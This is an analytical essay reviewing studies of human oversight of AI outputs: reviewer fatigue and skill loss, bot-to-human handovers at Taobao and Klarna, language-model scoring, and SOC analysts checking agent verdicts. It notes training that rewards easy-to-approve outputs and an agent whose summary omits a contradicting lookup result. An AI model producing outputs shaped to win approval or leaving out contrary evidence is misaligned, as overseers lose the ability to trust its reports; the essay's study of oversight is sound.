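Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so she starts to approve them on quick impressions. The agent also does the work she would have learned from, so her skill and judgement decline and she catches fewer errors. If the vendor uses her approvals to train the next version, the training rewards outputs that are easy to approve, which makes careful checking even rarer.

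In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on these interviews to describe developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and willing to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But the developers also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, so approving finished steps was only part of their oversight.

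Some direct evidence suggests that skill matters too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The claim that overseeing agents causes people's skills to decline is based mostly on studies of other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy, and a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model. Neither the doctors nor the writers were approving an agent's actions. Researchers could test the claim directly by measuring reviewers' unaided skill, having some of them supervise agents for several months, and then testing everyone again.

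The decline within a session in Anthropic's study doesn't show that reviewers lost skill, because they may have been tired and could recover overnight without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill. Dissanayake and colleagues also found no link between experience with AI agents and success in catching defects. If using agents eroded skill quickly, experienced users should have done worse, although the study's 36 participants were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

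Mitchell and colleagues say the last step, in which training on careless approvals makes matters worse, could happen without anybody intending it, but they don't identify a product where this has happened.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

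It is harder to tell whether the loss of skill would outweigh the benefits. Autopilots spare pilots hours of continuous attention, and *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* credits them with making flying safer, although relying on them can make pilots complacent. A shop might likewise accept a less practised supervisor if the tool made far fewer mistakes than she used to, but this would be a poor choice if only a practised supervisor could catch the mistakes that remained.

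### Rotation, training and practice without the tool

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, including rotation, in which staff move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work. Rotation should help most against fatigue, but its benefit appears limited. In Anthropic's study, the hit rate would have risen only to about 17% even if a fresh reviewer had replaced every tired one and fatigue had caused all of the decline over a session. A colleague who takes over in the middle of a case also knows less about it than the person she replaces.

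Training is more promising if it shows people their own mistakes. Participants in the programming experiment resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects in their first three tasks. After seeing their results, they resolved 18 of 35 in the next three. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed, and they still missed almost half of the defects.

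General warnings look less useful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, since people who are more involved with agents may hear about more incidents. But telling people about incidents at other companies is unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

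A company can give staff feedback on their own work by planting known errors among the real outputs, as Anthropic's vendor did. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to a missed error with a break, a rotation or more training. They also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may be tempted to use the results in performance reviews. If a planted error is a refund, the company must make sure that approving it pays no money.

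The case for practising without the tool comes largely from aviation. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic after its automatic flight system handed control to the crew. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes, and guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly fly by hand.

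This advice came from accident investigations, but it hasn't removed the problem. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013, long after the industry had begun to reform its training. The comparison with office work is also loose, because a pilot practises the task she may have to take over, while a supervisor who approves refunds seldom has to take over within seconds.

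Still, the practice would take little enough time that the shop could try it. A supervisor who decided 20 refunds a week from the original messages and records, at four minutes each, would spend 80 minutes on them. She would keep her knowledge of ordinary cases, and the shop could compare her decisions with the tool's. But the practice wouldn't make her read the sixtieth prompt of the day any more carefully.

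New staff may need practice at deciding without the tool more than experienced staff do, because experienced staff can fall back on what they once knew. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes how a senior pilot used the name "children of the magenta line" for younger colleagues who had come to depend on the computer-drawn course on their displays and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. A new supervisor who starts by approving the tool's refunds has no earlier skill to maintain, so she should first decide some refunds herself.

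## What do customer-facing staff check, and when should they take over from a bot?

Customer-facing staff often correct replies or records drafted by an AI tool before they are sent or saved. In other companies, a bot talks to the customer while a member of staff watches and steps in if the conversation goes wrong. Elsewhere nobody watches, and staff learn of the case only when the customer comes back to complain. The later staff step in, the less they know about the case and the angrier the customer is likely to be.

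### Correcting drafts and records

Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace in China, started with an AI assistant that drafted messages for customer service staff. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes the assistant as it was used in early 2024. It looked at the customer's order and earlier conversations, then drafted one message briefly summarising the problem and another proposing a solution, which staff could send. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), an early study of generative AI on a support desk, also examined a tool that helped staff, who still decided what to tell the customer.

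*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what correcting AI outputs involves, using interviews with 13 people who answer calls for a power grid in China. The software these staff use transcribes each call as it happens, drafts a description of the problem and fills in parts of a form.

The staff pay most attention to details that somebody will act on. For example, the software uses the caller's address to derive the local supply unit, which affects who gets the job. One team leader said there would be many errors if staff simply accepted the default. Phone numbers arrived in fragments, so staff retyped them. The software also confused words that sound alike and struggled with Cantonese and strong accents. On calls longer than half an hour, it sometimes stopped transcribing after 10 or 15 minutes.

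The drafted descriptions were often too long and didn't use the company's standard terms. The team leader said she might have finished faster by typing the text herself. Still, most of the staff liked the tool. One said he couldn't do without it for addresses. When his headset failed, he continued a call by reading the customer's words on the screen.

These staff have an advantage over a supervisor who approves refunds, because they heard the caller. They can compare the draft with what they remember, and ask the caller if they aren't sure of a house number. But the interviews don't show how many errors they catch, because people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and Qin and colleagues didn't compare finished forms with recordings. All 13 interviewees also worked at the same centre.

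### Why some staff skip the check

Some people don't check a draft even when they have the facts in front of them. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), call this complacency, by which they mean deliberately neglecting to check AI outputs. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, who played service workers in written scenarios. In one experiment, the 160 participants were actual retail workers.

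In the first experiment, which was typical, participants read a shop's opening hours and its rule that shipping was free on orders over $50, then accepted or rejected four AI-written social media posts. One post said the shop was open around the clock, and another offered free shipping on every order. Beforehand, some participants were told to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while the others were told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

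Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent. Each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting the wrong opening hours by about 75%, but made no clear difference to whether participants accepted the two correct posts. The pattern was similar when the retail employees reviewed an AI report that wrongly said customers had praised the choice of colours. Years of experience in retail didn't clearly protect them.

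In a scenario similar to the laptop case, a customer wanted a refund and mentioned a missing charger, but the AI's report left the charger out. Participants who felt less accountable tended to be more complacent, mainly when the procedure was complicated and they had several urgent tasks waiting. In a scenario about a warranty claim, more complacent participants were more inclined to accept a wrong letter when their employer judged them on following the procedure, but not when it judged them on the result.

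Accountability seems to help, but the experiments don't show that a manager can create much of it by announcing a review. Le and Kunz randomly assigned the instructions, but their main analyses use how accountable people felt, and careful people may feel more accountable whatever the instruction. In the first experiment, the stricter instruction raised the average feeling of accountability only from 5.63 to 6.07. Using the paper's coefficients, a shift that size changes the odds of accepting the wrong opening hours by about 7%. Judging staff on results may work better, but staff would then have to learn the results, and most customers never report back on a reply.

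### An experiment with 680,676 chats

In May 2024, Taobao built an agent that could hold the conversation itself. It worked out the customer's problem, asked questions and carried out a solution from the company's standard procedures. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the experiment that Alibaba ran before giving the agent to everyone. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

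The company randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 worked with the agent and 345 without it. The researchers used data from the previous two weeks to compare how each worker's results changed. The study covers 680,676 chats.

Software identified the chats in both groups that the AI agent could handle. These made up about 6% of the total and were standard problems, mostly questions about payments and promotions. Workers with the agent supervised it on these chats and answered all the others themselves, while workers in the comparison group answered everything. Two programs monitored the agent's conversations, one for signs of frustration in the customer's messages and the other for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over whenever she thought it necessary.

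The duration of chats that the agent could take fell by 16.8%, and customers' ratings of them fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of the other chats, which people still handled entirely themselves, rose by 0.091 points. The researchers suggest that staff who had handed some conversations to the agent could concentrate better on the rest. Consistent with this, these staff switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat looking at something else.

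Across all chats, ratings didn't change significantly, largely because the agent took so few of them. If both effects stayed the same as its share grew, the losses would cancel the gains once the agent had about 18% of the chats, and beyond that the average rating would fall. The effects would probably change well before then. But a company that tries a bot on 6% of its chats and sees a stable average shouldn't assume the average will hold when the bot takes half.

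Ratings are also an incomplete measure, since customers rated only 17% of chats. Wang and colleagues therefore counted repeat contacts too, where a customer came back about the same problem within seven days. These rose by 2.3 percentage points for the agent's chats, which could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent probably left a few more problems unsolved.

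### The four ways a chat could end

Wang and colleagues then split the agent's chats by what happened in them. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration as reported | Duration, exact | Rating (points) | Repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a request beyond the agent, and staff took over | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
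| Software found frustration, and staff took over | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 |
| Staff took over on their own judgement | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 (weak evidence) |
| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 | No clear change |

The two duration columns differ because the researchers measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the changes as percentages, which makes little difference for small changes but distorts large ones. A chat that would have taken a person eight minutes took about four minutes longer after a frustration alert, and nearly four minutes less if the agent finished it alone.

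Duration here means the length of the whole conversation, so it measures the customer's time better than the company's labour. In a technical handover, the bot had already handled about a third of the exchanges before a staff member took over. The chat took longer for the customer, but the staff member may have spent less time on it than if she had handled it from the start.

The comparison between workers with and without the agent is randomised, but these four comparisons rest on matching. For each of the agent's chats, the researchers looked for a human one with the same kind of problem, a similarly urgent and annoyed first message, and a customer and worker with similar histories. Matching can't account for how customers behave later in the chat. Suppose one customer in ten gets angry whoever answers. When the agent answers, the software puts those customers into the frustration group,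 but their matches are ordinary human chats, nine in ten of which stay calm. The frustration group's ratings would therefore look poor even if the agent had done as well as a person.

The last row of the table is more worrying for the same reason. Customers who were never handed over to a person should have had simple problems and good tempers, yet their ratings were 0.858 points lower. The four rating losses, weighted by their shares, add up to about 0.45 points, which is close to the randomised result. About two-thirds of that loss comes from chats that no person took over, so even perfect handovers would leave most of it in place.

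These customers came back no more often than people served by staff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the customers disliked how the agent communicated. The experiment didn't test this. The agent dates from 2024, and newer models may write in a way customers prefer.

### Why frustrated customers were hard to win back

Staff who took over after a frustration alert put in less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages compared with 10.0 after a technical alert. They also took fewer initiatives, such as explaining or following up unprompted. A language model rated their messages as no less sympathetic, but they asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions. Wang and colleagues describe this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

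One fewer message seems too small a difference to explain a loss of 0.928 points. Most of the damage had probably happened before staff took over. Frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat, whereas technical alerts and staff's own takeovers came much earlier, while customers were still fairly calm. When staff took over on their own judgement, they worked about as hard as they did after technical alerts, and the loss was smaller, at 0.524 points. This fits the idea that timing matters, although staff may also have chosen the chats they thought they could save.

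Pay may also have contributed. Workers in both groups were paid by volume for chats that the agent could take, so pay doesn't explain the difference between the groups. For all other chats, a quality bonus multiplied their pay. A worker handling an angry customer and an ordinary customer at the same time therefore had a financial reason to attend to the ordinary one. A company that wants staff to rescue bad conversations should at least avoid paying them more when they neglect those conversations.

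### When the bot should hand over

The Taobao results suggest deciding, as far as possible, which chats need a person before the bot replies. In 44% of its chats, the bot began a conversation it couldn't finish. Those customers were no less satisfied, but they lost time that better sorting at the start would have saved. A shop can also choose subjects where a mistake would be expensive, such as disputed payments or reports of a laptop catching fire, and send those chats straight to a person.

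Once the chat has begun, the most reliable signals that staff should take over are events in the conversation. A customer who asks to speak to a person should get one immediately, and Spanish law will soon require companies to offer this. Other signals are a new request outside the bot's range, a customer who rejects the bot's account of the problem, and a figure that doesn't match the company's records. Staff should still treat frustration as a signal, but only as a last resort.

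An example chat in the appendix to the Taobao study shows why. A customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent first guessed that the question was about a closed transaction. When the customer answered "No", it apologised without explaining anything. The customer then sent a screenshot, and the agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. After the handover, a worker found a service fee missing from the refund and paid it back.

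The model that scored the customer's mood in this chat never rated it above 2 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative), so a program that intervened only when it detected anger would have let the conversation continue. A rule that compared 653 with 598 would have caught the problem in the customer's second message, and so would a rule triggered by "No" followed by a restatement of the problem.

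Emotion is even harder to measure on the phone. Staff at the power grid's call centre also had software that warned them about the caller's tone. One of them told Qin and colleagues that it relied on volume alone and often classified a normal voice as a bad attitude. Most staff ignored the warnings because they could hear how the customer felt.

How early a person should take over depends on how much staff time an unnecessary handover takes. A sensible starting rule is to let the bot correct itself once, then hand over if the customer rejects the second answer too. Two wrong answers are enough to annoy most people, and handing over after the first would bring in staff every time a customer had phrased something badly. For a large refund or a safety question, a person should take over after one rejected answer. The matched comparisons can't establish the best threshold. A shop could test the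 two rules by randomly assigning half its chats to each and comparing ratings, repeat contacts and staff time.

### What the person needs to see

Workers at Taobao had about three chats open at once, so someone taking over from a bot has perhaps half a minute to understand the case. In the example, the worker asked the customer to wait and then to confirm the order number, but by then the customer had already written "Where is my money?"

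The handover screen should therefore start with the reason for the handover, such as "Customer says 55 is missing from the refund." Below it, she needs the same original messages and records as on the refund screen, and anything the bot has promised or ruled out. She may have to keep or withdraw those promises. In the example, she also needed to know that the bot had just told the customer there was no issue with the refund, or she might have repeated it in her first message.

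Earlier searches should also stay on the screen. One call-centre worker described a customer who wanted to check more than 20 electricity meters in one call. The system cleared each result when the next appeared, so the worker had to keep scrolling back through the transcript. Someone taking over from a bot needs to see the earlier searches even more, because they did none of them themselves.

When a staff member takes over from the bot, they should tell the customer that a person is now helping and say what they already know, for example, "I can see that you paid 653 and got 598 back."

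### Whether supervisors should also handle their own chats

A company could give all its bot supervision to specialists. With nothing else to attend to, they might notice trouble sooner and step in faster. But they would spend all day with customers annoyed by a bot. Wang and colleagues warn of emotional exhaustion and a gradual loss of skill. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, asked "who wants that?" in the interview with Tuck School of Business, and suggested extra training, incentives and recognition for people in the role.

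At Taobao, the same staff supervised the bot and answered their own chats. The main measured benefit was that their own chats improved, and a company whose supervisors only watch the bot might lose this. But a worker busy with her own chat may not notice that the bot's customer is losing patience.

Alibaba didn't test specialists, so choosing between specialist and mixed roles is partly guesswork. Mixed roles look better for a company whose bot takes a small share of chats, provided that the software gives early alerts and nobody supervises more chats than they can follow. If the bot takes most of the chats, there may not be enough ordinary work for everyone. Short turns as a specialist would then be a reasonable compromise, since they limit both exhaustion and loss of practice.

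### Repairing decisions that worked as intended

Staff also have to deal with customers when the system has made no mistake. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service that carries several passengers in one vehicle. Software chooses the route and the order of stops to suit the passengers as a group, so one passenger may face an infuriating detour, and the driver is the only person she can complain to.

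The drivers described four kinds of work this creates. They looked ahead for decisions that would cause trouble, and one watched a passenger's face in the mirror as soon as a detour came up on the screen. They apologised for delays they hadn't caused. They explained decisions without knowing the reasons, usually by working out plausible ones. And they adjusted the service, for example by letting somebody out near a stop instead of at it. One admitted to speeding to make up for lost time.

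Customer service staff do similar work when a tool correctly refuses a refund because the deadline has passed. The customer wants to know why, and if the screen doesn't show the tool's reason, staff may make one up in good faith. This can leave a company with invented policies even if its bot never hallucinates. Staff who take over should therefore see the rule behind the decision and any exceptions they are authorised to make. If they can't make exceptions, they can only repeat the refusal after the customer has waited to speak to a person.

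This work leaves almost no record. The ride service's logs may show that a driver left the route but not that he was calming a passenger, and if he succeeds, there is no complaint to count. Sohn and colleagues warn against turning the work into another way to measure staff. A modest alternative is a button that lets staff mark a decision as correct but hard to defend. If 40 people a month press it for the same refund rule, the rule probably needs changing. The study covers only drivers, who sit in the same vehicle as their passengers, so chat staff may well face less pressure.

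### Reading conversations afterwards

Contact centres checked their staff's work long before they had bots. A quality reviewer picks some finished conversations and marks each on a form, for example on whether the answer was right, whether it followed the procedure and whether the tone was polite. For a bot's conversations, the form also needs to cover whether any rule the bot stated exists, whether the bot should have handed over sooner and, if the customer made a complaint, whether anybody opened a case.

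Part of the sample has to be random, and the rest can come from chats where problems are likely, such as those involving large refunds or those in which the customer asked the same question twice. The number of replies to read can be calculated from how rare the bad ones are.

Since people can read only a fraction of the conversations, companies are tempted to have a language model score them all. The Taobao study offers some evidence of how accurate this is. It used a model to rate the empathy, questions, solutions and initiative in what staff wrote after a takeover. Two research assistants rated a random sample of 500 of these chats without seeing the model's ratings, and settled their disagreements by discussion. On every measure, the model's ratings matched theirs more than 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8.

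Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Correcting for chance matters when most conversations are fine. Suppose 10 replies in 100 are bad. A scorer that passes everything is right about 90 of them, but its kappa is 0. The shop's check from the first example caught 8 of the 10 bad replies and wrongly flagged 9 of the 90 good ones. It is right about only 89 replies but is clearly more useful. Its chance agreement would be about 76%, which gives a kappa of 0.53. By this standard, a kappa above 0.8 is very good.

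The test is weaker evidence for using the model to score bots, because the model rated messages from staff. The human assistants used the same instructions and examples as the model, so the test shows that the model applied the researchers' form much as people did, but not that the form measures what customers care about. The four measures also don't cover whether an answer is true, so a scorer without access to the current returns policy could give full marks to a confident, helpful-sounding reply that is false.

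The researchers also had the model repeat its ratings ten times, and the results hardly varied. Ratings must be consistent to be useful, but a model can make the same mistake every time. A company that wants to rely on automated scores should have reviewers mark a random set of its own conversations, including many that the model passed, and work out how often the model catches each kind of fault.

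Ratings can also be unfair to staff. At Taobao, a worker who took over chats with frustrated customers would have had lower ratings than a colleague who took on technical handovers, even if the first worker was better at the job. Managers should compare staff only with others who took over similar chats. Otherwise, staff will learn to avoid angry customers.

### Companies that brought people back

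Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known company to have changed its mind about replacing staff. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. It also said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Fortune (2024) reported this claim and Klarna's decision to stop hiring.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). In the same Fortune article, a Klarna spokesperson said the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service workers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people log in and work from home. Siemiatkowski hoped this arrangement would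 eventually replace a few thousand outsourced staff.

A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of all inquiries, the same share as at the start. The company had changed its plan for the remaining third. Some accounts make it sound as if Klarna had given up on the bot. Tuck School of Business, for example, writes that Klarna scaled down its AI system. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat issues since the launch. Siemiatkowski may still have been right about quality, since customers at Taobao, too, could be unhappy with a chat and not come back.

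It also isn't clear who will get to speak to a person. Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. A month later, according to ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’*, he described human service as a "VIP" option that customers would pay for. If only customers who pay for human service can reach a person, the others lose their easiest way to question a wrong answer.

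Surveys suggest that large staff cuts have been less common than the headlines imply. Gartner, a research firm that sells advice to service managers and others, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025. Only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% had stable staffing and were handling more customers (Gartner, 2025).

Other figures from the same survey suggest further cuts. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) reports that over 80% of organisations expect to reduce their staff. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made or planned layoffs in response to AI by early 2027, and 63% were reducing staff by not replacing people who left. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20% unless many of the reductions had other causes or had barely begun. A Gartner analyst quoted in Gartner (2026) offered another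 explanation in March, that companies were cutting staff "to fund AI" and not because the technology was ready.

Reports that companies are generally returning to human staff are based mostly on forecasts. Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the companies that expected to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had blamed AI for job cuts would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Neither figure is a count of companies that have already dropped planned cuts or rehired staff, and the second prediction will be hard to check because the job titles will be different.

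How well staff check a bot's work may depend less on how many of them there are than on what else they have to do. In Gartner's survey, 85% of leaders were adding tasks to frontline jobs. If supervising a bot is one of those tasks and the old workload stays the same, staff will be checking under the conditions in which Le and Kunz found that a lack of accountability affected complacency most.

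## How do security analysts check the AI outputs they work with?

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) work through alerts, which are automatic warnings of possible attacks on the organisation's computers or network. Most alerts are false alarms. If someone wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the attacker has every reason not to reveal the mistake, whereas a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain.

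### From alert to verdict

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes the work at a university security operations centre (SOC) where students handle alerts first. An analyst takes an alert from the queue and reads its details, such as the time and the addresses of the computers involved. She then enriches it by gathering context from other systems, such as whether an address has a bad reputation. Finally, she records her findings and either closes the alert as a false alarm or escalates it to a more experienced analyst with access to more systems.

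AI can help with any of these steps or take them over. Banstola and colleagues built an agent that does most of the work up to the verdict. In their example, the agent receives an alert that a computer on the network has contacted a suspicious website. It looks up the site's reputation, then searches the network logs to identify the computer and its owner. It reports that the computer is probably compromised and recommends isolating it. An analyst reviews the report and can send the agent back with further instructions.

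If an alert is wrongly escalated, a senior analyst may spend 20 minutes on a harmless computer, but she will probably discover the mistake because she is looking at the case. A wrongly closed alert is usually not reviewed again. The attacker can carry on for weeks, while the records contain a plausible explanation of why the alert was harmless. Another analyst may use that explanation to close the next similar alert.

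Escalating everything isn't practical either. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by the security vendor Vectra AI in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. A tool that reads alerts nobody would otherwise open can therefore be useful even if it misses some attacks, as long as staff don't assume every alert it closes is harmless.

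### Asking for an explanation or a verdict

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied what analysts ask a language model when they can use it as they like. Over ten months from May 2023, 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent 3,090 usable queries to OpenAI's GPT-4. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, says it came from eSentire's centres in Ireland and Canada.

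About 31% of the queries were about commands, and analysts often asked what a command did. Another 22% were about writing, such as improving an incident description, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. They did so in 3% of the 950 queries about commands, and all of these requests came from seven analysts.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to make the decision themselves. But the 4% figure measures what analysts asked for, which may differ from what they relied on. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so the analyst could take a verdict from the answer without asking for one.

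The set-up also gave analysts little reason to ask for verdicts. The model had no access to the internet or eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from entering confidential data. A model given only a single command has little basis for judging whether an attack is under way.

The study didn't measure whether the answers were right or how carefully analysts checked them. One analyst stopped using the tool after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it despite apparent errors. All the analysts were volunteers, and one sent about 600 of the queries. eSentire helped to fund the research. In CSIRO's press release, one of the researchers says that this way of working "builds trust" and frees up time, but the study didn't directly measure either.

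### Summaries of finished investigations

After an incident, an analyst writes a short summary for people such as managers, auditors and lawyers. Many never read the underlying records, so they can't correct a mistake in the summary. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested AI summaries with 18 analysts at Google and 50 past incidents. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

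In the first part, analysts read the case records and compared the original human summary with one the model had written alone. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They reported missing details in 35% of the AI summaries and factual errors in 42%, but factual errors in only 4% of the human summaries.

Some of the errors were serious. One AI summary implied that the company's defences had blocked a piece of malware before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another included a claim that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the records didn't mention. Some omissions may be due to the instructions, which specified two or three sentences without technical words. The human summaries had gaps too, and one analyst complained of "hallucinations" in one of them. Analysts credited the AI with useful details in 41% of comparisons.

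In the second part, analysts edited AI drafts, and 44 of the 75 drafts needed at least one factual correction. Two analysts who hadn't taken part then compared the edited summaries with the original human-written ones. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons and rated the two as equal in another 11%.

This is weaker evidence for writing summaries jointly with AI than it seems. The people who wrote the original summaries may have been under pressure from live incidents, while the editors were taking part in an experiment. Participants also wrote some summaries from scratch during the experiment, and comparing the edited drafts with those would have been fairer. The two judges gave a preference but didn't count the errors that remained after editing. Five of the editors thought that AI drafts led to better summaries, five thought that writing from scratch did, and three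 saw no difference.

Writing a summary can also help analysts check their investigation. One analyst said it forced them to step back and verify that they had answered all the original questions. Someone who corrects a finished draft may check every sentence and still miss a question the draft leaves out. Analysts could keep some of the benefit of writing the summary themselves by listing the main findings and open questions before they see the draft.

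### Students with and without a language model

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave the same security tasks to two focus groups of master's students. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The group with models did better on routine tasks. For example, 88% recognised that an email was harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. But on one of the hardest questions, several students with access to a model chose the wrong defence.

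Pekaric and colleagues conclude that language models can increase automation bias. They infer this from the students' answers, which were more alike in the group with models, and from mistakes on harder tasks. Measuring the bias directly would have required giving students some wrong suggestions and counting how many they accepted.

Two small groups can't show much about analysts in general. The students discussed their reasoning, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The groups' average ages were 31 and 27, and they may also have differed in experience. The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its text says that students with models often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems or copies) to the wrong threats, but its chart shows all of them matching it to ransomware, which the text describes as a suitable match. The study doesn't establish that models make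 working analysts less careful, but it is a good reason to test this in a proper experiment with them.

### What practitioners report online

In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit security forums. Of the posts that mentioned a use for language models, 43% discussed judging alerts or responding to incidents. Of those that described uses already adopted, only 18% did, compared with 28% for scripts and search queries and 26% for reports. An analyst can test a script or read through a report before anything depends on it, which may explain the difference.

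Only five posts described fully automatic handling of whole classes of alerts. In one, a self-described security chief had a system that could isolate computers and disable suspicious accounts. Another practitioner's team was more cautious, letting a model assess frequent, low-impact alerts and pass unusual ones to people.

Fifty-five posts were negative about the AI's reliability and three were positive. One practitioner's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Another reported that assessing an alert took less than two minutes, down from about 45, although the team still didn't let the tool take any action.

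Eighteen posts praised AI tools for removing false alarms, but practitioners can't easily judge how well the tools do this. One user said a tool reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. If one in 100,000 of the discarded items belonged to a real attack, the tool would discard about five items from real attacks a month, and the user would see only the alerts that remained.

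Nath and colleagues couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and people who discuss new tools online may be more interested in them than their coworkers are. The posts also predate the current models, so complaints about accuracy may be partly out of date.

### Checking a single verdict

An analyst who reviews an AI verdict should see the evidence beside it. In the example from Banstola and colleagues, the AI agent reported that a suspicious website was a confirmed attackers' server and that 17 of 95 security scanners had flagged it. The same lookup showed that none of the scanners had flagged the site's IP address. The agent attached its lookup results but left this one out of its summary. The verdict may still be right, since scanners may not know a new address yet, but the analyst should see both results before deciding.

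Singh and colleagues recommend showing log excerpts and other evidence by default, without a label such as "malicious". *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes a demonstration tool for a company's SOC that first wrote a summary and then added evidence to support it. A search for supporting evidence can miss facts that contradict the summary, so a tool should also look for innocent explanations, such as planned maintenance. Ordinary software should copy the log lines from their source, as with policy passages on the refund screen.

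The analyst should also be able to rerun the tool's searches. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the tool searched in the wrong place. In the suspicious website example, the alert gives the time in UTC, while the log that links addresses to computers uses US Eastern time, which was five hours behind. A tool that confused the two would search the wrong part of the log and might find no computer or identify the wrong one. The analyst can notice this mistake only if the tool shows the search as well as the result. Banstola and colleagues' agent logs each lookup, so an analyst can trace the steps behind its verdict.

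### Checking alerts that the tool closed

These checks don't help with alerts that a tool closes before any analyst sees them. For those, the security team can reopen a random sample each week and have someone investigate them from the original records. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the tool's. Kramer and colleagues suggest a similar regular review of summaries written with and without AI.

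Junior analysts could check some of the sampled alerts, as long as a senior colleague checked their verdicts. Nath and colleagues warn that tools are taking over the simple cases junior analysts learn from, and checking sampled alerts would give them some practice.

Checking a random sample of outputs is a good way to find common faults, such as regularly confusing time zones, but it will usually miss rare ones. Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts in a week, five of which belong to real attacks. If reviewers reopen 200 at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the five.

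Planted test alerts can help a security team measure how often rare attacks are caught. The team imitates an attack harmlessly, for example by logging in to a test account from an unusual country, and checks whether anybody escalates the alert. Because the team knows how many tests it planted, it can calculate a hit rate without waiting for real attacks. That rate will probably be too optimistic for new kinds of attack, since most tests will imitate known ones. The team must also make sure that nobody shuts down a working system in response to a test.

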